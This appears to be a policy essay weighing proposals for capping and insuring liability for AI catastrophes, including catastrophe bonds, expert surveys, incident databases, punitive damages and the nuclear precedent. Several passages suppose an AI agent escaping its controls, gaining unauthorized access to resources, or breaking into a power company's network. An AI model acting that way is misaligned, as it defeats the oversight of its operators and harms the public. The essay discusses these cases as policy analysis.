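| Risk multiple | Implied yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 25 |
| 5 | 1 in 50 |
| 11 | 1 in 100 |
| 119 | 1 in 1,000 |

We can't tell from the price alone which row is right. For hurricanes, analysts can calculate the multiple because they have a separate model of the expected loss, but AI has no reliable model of this kind. The last row is more plausible than it may look, because the nuclear pools' 1957 price for the top of Dresden's cover was at least 100 times the expected loss, even on the experts' most pessimistic estimate.

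The multiple on AI bonds would probably be unusually high. Reti and Weil point out that an AI catastrophe would also hit AI shares, so investors would lose on both at once, which rarely happens with hurricanes. Investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks, but they would want a higher coupon to cover the cost. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more about their models than investors do, so someone would still have to pay for an expert assessment before the bond could sell. They conclude that bonds can't replace underwriting and audits.

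The price would also depend on what triggers a payment. If a bond pays after a court awards damages, its price would reflect the chance of winning a lawsuit as well as the chance of an accident. A bond that pays when an AI system gains unauthorized access to a certain amount of resources would pay faster, but its price would reflect how often that happens, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A $500 million bond also pays the same amount after a $1 billion disaster as after a $1 trillion one, so it could help an insurer price a first layer of cover but wouldn't help Congress set a cap of $20 billion or $200 billion. To help with a cap that large, developers would have to issue several bonds that paid out at different levels of damage.

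Reti and Weil think even a failed sale would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors could also refuse to buy the bond because it was complicated or because they already owned too many AI shares.

Price differences between developers would be easier to interpret. Reti and Weil want part of the coupon to depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. If one developer paid 10% and another 14% on otherwise identical bonds, that would be some evidence that the first scored better on the index and that investors considered it safer, even if nobody knew the true probability for either.

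### Paying experts for honest probabilities

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests getting the probabilities from surveys of experts instead of from prices. Every developer that trained a model above a set level of computing power would have to join a government indemnity program and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts, including the developers' own, would regularly estimate how likely each disaster was for a model of a given size. For a disaster causing $1 trillion in harm, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion if the experts put the probability at 1 in 1,000, and $10 million if they put it at 1 in 100,000.

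The program would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards honest answers. Respondents also predict what everyone else will answer, and an answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of the experts choose 1 in 1,000 when the group had predicted 20%, those who chose it get a bonus. A respondent who expects most others to be honest does best, on average, by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the agency could exclude a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

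This would improve on the old nuclear indemnity fee, which depended only on a reactor's power. As Trout points out, an operator couldn't lower that fee by running the plant more safely. But the method rewards honest estimates, which can still be wrong. In the surveys described earlier, AI experts disagreed widely even though they had no fee to avoid, and nobody has shown that dishonesty was the reason.

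The method also works only if respondents predict each other's answers from their own knowledge rather than from a recent poll. Trout would bar participants from surveying experts just before the government does. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys a panel of AI experts every month and publishes the results, so the government might have to restrict other people's research to protect its own survey.

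### Collecting incidents before fixing a backstop

CSIS wants the government to gather data first. NIST would run an anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on the system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses since 1976. People who report to the aviation system get some protection from enforcement and send in tens of thousands of reports a year. Companies would report routine AI incidents voluntarily on similar terms, and a new law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. An Illinois law adopted in July 2026 already requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

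Actuaries would use the reports to estimate how often each kind of failure happens in each sector. State insurance regulators would compile the AI exclusions they have approved into a national map of what businesses can't insure. Congress would then know which losses private insurers exclude and could design a backstop for them. CSIS warns that a backstop passed before this data exists would be "authorized in the dark".

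This is the best of the proposals for ordinary losses, since it relies on counting what happens and costs little, but it would take far too long for catastrophes. If the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, ten years without one would favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.1. Reaching a factor of 20 would take roughly 330 such years. Near misses could shorten that, but only if analysts could estimate how close each one came to disaster.

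Reports of severe AI incidents may also be harder to share than CSIS suggests. CSIS argues that AI incident reports, unlike reports of software flaws, give attackers little help. That is true when an AI system invents a medical billing code, but a report on how an AI agent broke into a power company's network could be very useful to an attacker, and such incidents matter more for a cap.

The backstop has a cost even if it never pays out, although CSIS describes it as free if private insurers cope without it. The expected cost to taxpayers is the chance of a payment multiplied by its size, and that chance probably can't be estimated from the incidents in the database. As the Bureau of the Budget objected in 1956, such a promise is also worth money to the companies it protects, and it may make them less careful.

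CSIS wants Congress to define in advance which AI failures would qualify and who would certify them, and this part of the plan doesn't depend on loss data. The drug company Merck spent years in court with its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack because the policies excluded acts of war and nobody had settled whether the attack was one.

### The case for capping now

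If none of these methods can produce a reliable probability of catastrophe soon, lawmakers who want one before they set a cap may wait indefinitely. Trout argues for acting anyway. He points out that a company's liability is already limited to what it can pay before it goes bankrupt. A cap above that level, combined with compulsory insurance, could leave victims better off than unlimited claims against a bankrupt company. He also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that AI's benefits to the public justify keeping them affordable.

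The argument about bankruptcy is stronger than the one about premiums, because an insurer can limit its own exposure in the policy whether or not the law limits the developer's. A cap above what the developer and its insurer can pay together makes no difference to the victims. Most of the benefit comes from the compulsory insurance.

Trout and colleagues also warn against waiting for a disaster. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and halted large building projects because their loans required it. Congress passed the terrorism program the following year, and an earlier program might have prevented some of the disruption. That is a good reason to prepare a backstop for insurers and their customers, but it doesn't show that developers need a limit on what they owe.

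The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, estimates that the United States could lose about $200 billion of output over a decade if insurers don't support the use of AI. The company got this figure by adjusting one measure, the country's readiness for AI, in a forecast by the International Monetary Fund. The estimate concerns the value of insurance in general and is unrelated to the $200 billion in Trout's remark about caps.

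Supporters of an early cap can reply that a wrong figure needn't last. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout recommends an expiry date or a schedule that makes companies take on more of the risk over time. That would help, but revision can be slow. The nuclear total stayed at $560 million for 25 years, and the latest extension of the Act runs for 40 years. In 1975, manufacturers that relied on the protection pressed Congress to renew it. A later increase also doesn't help the victims of an earlier accident unless Congress votes them extra money.

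If lawmakers have to guess, they have reason to prefer a high cap that expires soon. A cap that is too low leaves victims unpaid and makes some worthwhile precautions look like a waste of money. A cap that is too high may discourage some investment, but it needn't raise the amount of insurance a developer has to buy, because the law can set that separately.

### The case for waiting, or for no cap

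In October 2026 the Trump administration was relying on ordinary liability law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, preferred it to new safety rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. On 9 October his AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm".

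A policy of this kind needs no risk estimate, even of the worst case, because courts add up the damage after it happens. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the usual argument for such a policy, that companies will test for risks and build protections before release if they expect to pay for the harm.

That depends on developers expecting to pay, and the law is unclear. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability law is strong enough. Few precedents settle how careful a developer must be, or how to divide blame between the developer and the customer who gave an AI agent its instructions.

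The administration's position on that question is also unclear. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, notes that the White House's March 2026 framework recommended that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully. Under such a rule, a developer would have no liability under state law if a terrorist used its model to make a weapon. This would amount to a cap of zero for that kind of catastrophe, and the administration didn't offer a loss estimate for it either.

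Gabriel Weil, a law professor and co-author of the bond proposal, proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was also risking a much larger one. He argues that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster so large that nobody would be left to pay or to sue. Suppose an AI agent causes $100 million of damage while escaping its controls, and a jury decides that the same conduct had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the larger disaster is $1 billion, so the developer would owe $1.1 billion in total. A $500 million liability cap would reduce that by $600 million.

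Weil's method depends on the same missing probability. If the jury estimated it at 1 in a million instead, the punitive damages would fall from $1 billion to $10 million. A jury would have a real accident to examine, which Congress doesn't have now, but no better record of how often such accidents turn into catastrophes. Trout objects that juries' estimates would vary widely, that accidents closely related to the uninsurable risk might be hard to find, and that the damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also suspects that developers would consider spending on good lawyers a safer investment than spending on safety research.

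Lawmakers could also require developers to carry liability insurance without capping what they owe. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that car insurers fund honest crash testing because they pay the claims, and that AI insurers would have the same reason to judge developers accurately. But even without a cap, lawmakers would have to set the amount of coverage required, and insurers' capacity would probably determine it.

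*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) argues that liability under existing common law won't be enough, because courts are slow and most cases settle without an expert investigation. It proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the frontier developers, that would set standards and review incidents. The insurer could start without an agreed probability of catastrophe, since the members would be insuring each other and could change their contributions as they learned more. They would still have to decide how much each member contributes, and a developer that considered itself safer than the rest would object to paying an equal share.

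### Does the nuclear precedent justify a cap?

Trout calls the nuclear scheme a successful precedent, and parts of it have worked. Insurers formed pools, inspected plants and paid the claims from Three Mile Island. But those claims came to about $71 million, when the cap was $560 million, and no American accident since has come close to the cap. The limit on liability has therefore not been tested in the scheme's nearly seventy years.

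The history is also weak evidence that insurers needed government protection before they would offer cover. CSIS writes that private insurers would cover nuclear, terrorism and pandemic risks only after a government agreed to absorb the catastrophic losses. But the nuclear insurance pools had offered $60 million to $65 million per plant by May 1956, more than a year before the Act passed. They may have expected a law, since Anderson had already announced his proposal. Still, the companies that refused to go ahead without a liability limit were mainly manufacturers and utilities.

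Congress capped nuclear companies' liability mainly because they refused to build reactors without a cap, and the Supreme Court accepted that reason in the Duke Power case. AI developers haven't made the same threat. They have built and sold frontier models for years without a statutory cap, and Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public while warning investors that losses from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance. A cap might persuade developers to build more or faster, but Congress would have to explain why it wanted that.

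A cap on AI liability would therefore need its own justification, and the most plausible is a bargain. Developers would accept liability without proof of fault, carry compulsory insurance and help pay for each other's accidents, and in return the law would limit what they owed. Victims of most accidents would probably gain, but victims of the very worst would lose any compensation they could have recovered above the cap. To judge whether the exchange was fair, Congress would need to know how often damage would exceed the cap and by how much, and none of the proposals yet provides either estimate.
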